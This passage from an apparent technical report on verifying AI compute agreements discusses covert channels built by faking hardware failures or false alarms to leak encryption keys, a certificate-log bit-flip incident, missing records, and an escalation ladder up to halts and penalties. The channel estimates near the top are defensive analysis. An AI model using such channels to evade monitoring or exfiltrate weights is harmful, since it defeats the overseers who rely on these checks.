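From outside the data centre, such a failure looks like an answer that breaks off, so an operator could fake failures to send hidden messages. If an answer can have up to 8,000 tokens, choosing where to break it off can convey about 13 bits. With 96 failures a day, the operator could send about 1,250 bits a day. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take millions of years, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only 20 failures, or about five hours.

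Cankaya and colleagues suggest screening the sealed traffic for suspicious failure rates. If that is not enough, the gateway could interrupt some answers itself. The recipient of a hidden message could not tell these interruptions from the operator's, but some customers would lose their answers.

The right size for this budget is hard to determine. Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate at one every 18 minutes for 100,000 chips, or 160 a day for 200,000. Yet their job on 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, which would be only about 58 a day for 200,000 chips if each server holds eight. If the budget were 160 a day and the true rate were 58, an operator could fake about 100 failures a day without exceeding the budget. The parties should therefore measure the rate at each site and lower the budget as the hardware improves.

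The verifier could abuse failures as well. Its equipment in the secured cluster could report false mismatches in a pattern that reveals secret data. Even at one bit per alarm, 400 alarms a year would be enough to leak an encryption key. The operator should therefore be able to repeat every failed check on its own equipment.

### The flipped bit in Yeti 2022

Yeti 2022 was one of DigiCert's public logs for website certificates. In 2021, a single wrong bit made it unusable.

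*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how the error was found. On 30 June, Ayer's monitoring service, Cert Spotter, calculated the Merkle root of the log's first 65,569,149 entries, and the result did not match the root DigiCert had signed. Ayer reported the mismatch to a public mailing list, where Google's Chrome team confirmed that it had also seen problems. Ayer then traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. The hash of the certificate at that position was not in the tree.

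DigiCert reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before the company signed the root. Ayer tested this explanation by flipping each bit of the correct hash in turn. One of the 256 altered hashes was in the tree.

DigiCert could not repair the log. Finding different data that matched the damaged hash was infeasible. Correcting the hash would have changed the root, but DigiCert had already published a signed root for a log of that size. Publishing a second, different root for the same size would have looked like a split view.

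*Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) announced on 9 July that Chrome would stop accepting new receipts from the log on 21 July. O'Brien emphasised that there was no evidence DigiCert had done anything wrong, since hardware faults and even cosmic rays can flip a bit. Existing certificates continued to work because browsers required receipts from more than one log.

Ayer's test would also be useful for AI logs. A forger can't feasibly find a false record whose hash differs from the sealed value in one bit, because this is almost as hard as finding an exact match. If flipping one bit of a record's hash gives the sealed value, the verifier can accept the record and attribute the mismatch to a bit error. The parties could then list the damaged hash as an agreed exception and keep the log, since the proofs for its other entries would still work. Unlike browsers, which can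 switch to another certificate log, an AI operator cannot replace a year of history. Calculating every hash on two machines before signing would probably prevent most such errors.

A record can be repaired if the sealed values are right and only the stored data are wrong. In March 2022, Let's Encrypt identified 370 corrupted entries in one of its logs. According to its incident report, *Oak 2022* (2022), it retrieved the correct data from Google's copy of the log 29 minutes later.

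Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* reviews 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Six came from accepting certificates faster than the log could add them, and six from storing data in an unsuitable way. Cosmic rays caused two, and a security breach caused only one. This is a good reason to look for an innocent explanation first. However, operators of certificate logs have little to gain from cheating, so tampering could cause a much larger share of failures in AI logs.

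### Records the operator cannot produce

A missing record should count as a separate outcome, because the verifier has found nothing false in it. Records can disappear without any tampering. In 2022, DigiCert reported unrecoverable database failures in two more Yeti logs, and DeBlasio (2022) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* that Chrome would retire them too.

To check a step in Alimoğlu's design, the verifier needs the step's input, output and context (such as the model version or a tool's reply), and the rules for comparing answers. If any of these does not arrive within the retention period, the check ends without a re-run and the result is "unavailable". The period begins when the sealed value enters a public ledger, so even if an outage delays the sealing, the record can't expire before anyone is able to ask for it.

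When the verifier has no data to check, the result does not show who is to blame. The operator may have refused to send the data, the network may have failed, or the verifier may have lost the reply. Alimoğlu's design cannot distinguish these cases because it keeps no proof of when the verifier asked or what the operator delivered.

Alimoğlu makes the operator responsible for keeping records available, because otherwise a cheater could gain by losing them, and because the operator chooses the storage and can pay for backups. Suppose the operator keeps one copy of each record and loses one record in 10,000. A verifier who requests 11,000 records a day would then find 1.1 missing per day on average. With a second copy that fails independently, this would fall to about one in 25 years.

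The rule is unfair to an operator whose verifier is careless or falsely claims that a record never arrived. Evidence of the exchange would help. The verifier could post a hash of each request in a public log, and the operator could give the encrypted record to an independent custodian in return for a timestamped receipt. The operator could then show when it had submitted the record, even if the verifier's connection was down.

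Alimoğlu's software returns the same verdict for missing and false records. An agreement should count them separately because they call for different responses. If all the missing records come from one disk, the verifier should first send a technician, but if they all concern one customer, it has reason to suspect that somebody deleted them.

### From a question to a penalty

Baker and colleagues set out a range of responses to ambiguous findings, from a simple question to a penalty:

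1. The verifier asks the operator for clarification. In arms control, permanent commissions of experts from both sides have helped to settle misunderstandings.
2. It repeats computations that gave a large discrepancy.
3. It samples more records, machines or staff interviews in the suspicious area. This is expensive for both sides, which gives the operator a reason to avoid careless errors.
4. It gets more intrusive access. A test that normally reports only "yes" or "no" may reveal more, and people may inspect the records directly, starting with the operator's own staff. In the extreme case, the verifier reads the operator's code.
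5. It demands a precautionary halt of some or all of the operator's clusters.
6. The enforcing parties impose part of a penalty, or impose the full penalty with some probability.

Baker and colleagues set no deadlines for these steps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to clarify it. An unresolved dispute goes to the treaty's Executive Council and may lead to an inspection. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips within 12 hours.

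The table uses the treaty's five days for clarification. The other times, and the division of responsibilities, are assumptions for a dispute between states.

| Step | Who decides | Time needed | Finished by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | joint commission of experts | 5 days | day 5 |
| Repeated checks | verifier's technicians | 1 day | day 6 |
| Wider sampling | verifier | 3 days | day 9 |
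| More intrusive access | joint commission, or the council if it disagrees | 7 days | day 16 |
| Precautionary halt | council of member states | 1 day | day 17 |
| Partial penalty | council of member states | 14 days | day 31 |

In the earlier example, a forbidden training run on 100,000 chips takes 29 days. A halt on day 17 leaves only 12 days to seal the records and find the mismatch. Running the first three steps at the same time would bring the halt forward to day 13. But on a one-gigawatt site the run takes 2.9 days, so it could finish before the operator had to answer the first question.

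At sites of that size, the halt has to come before the investigation is finished. The verifier could repeat the check within hours and stop part of the site if the record failed again. This is costly if the suspicion is wrong. At $2 an hour per chip, the price Baker and colleagues use in another estimate, idling 200,000 chips costs $9.6 million a day. Compensation for mistaken halts would make the rule easier to accept.

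No single party should control both the checking and the punishment. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. The accused state should not be able to veto a halt, or it could use the delay to finish the run. In a company, the decision is simpler because suspending one agent does little harm. The security team can withdraw the agent's access as soon as a record fails and ask for an explanation afterwards. The people who run the agent should not judge that explanation.

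Partial penalties are meant for an operator that spreads a serious violation over many ambiguous incidents. Suppose ten incidents each have a 30% chance of being a violation. If the parties punish an incident only when they are 95% sure it was a violation, the operator receives no penalty. If they impose 30% of the full penalty for each incident, the total equals three full penalties. An honest operator with ten unexplained faults would receive the same total, so the parties should use partial penalties only for incidents that remain unclear after a thorough investigation.
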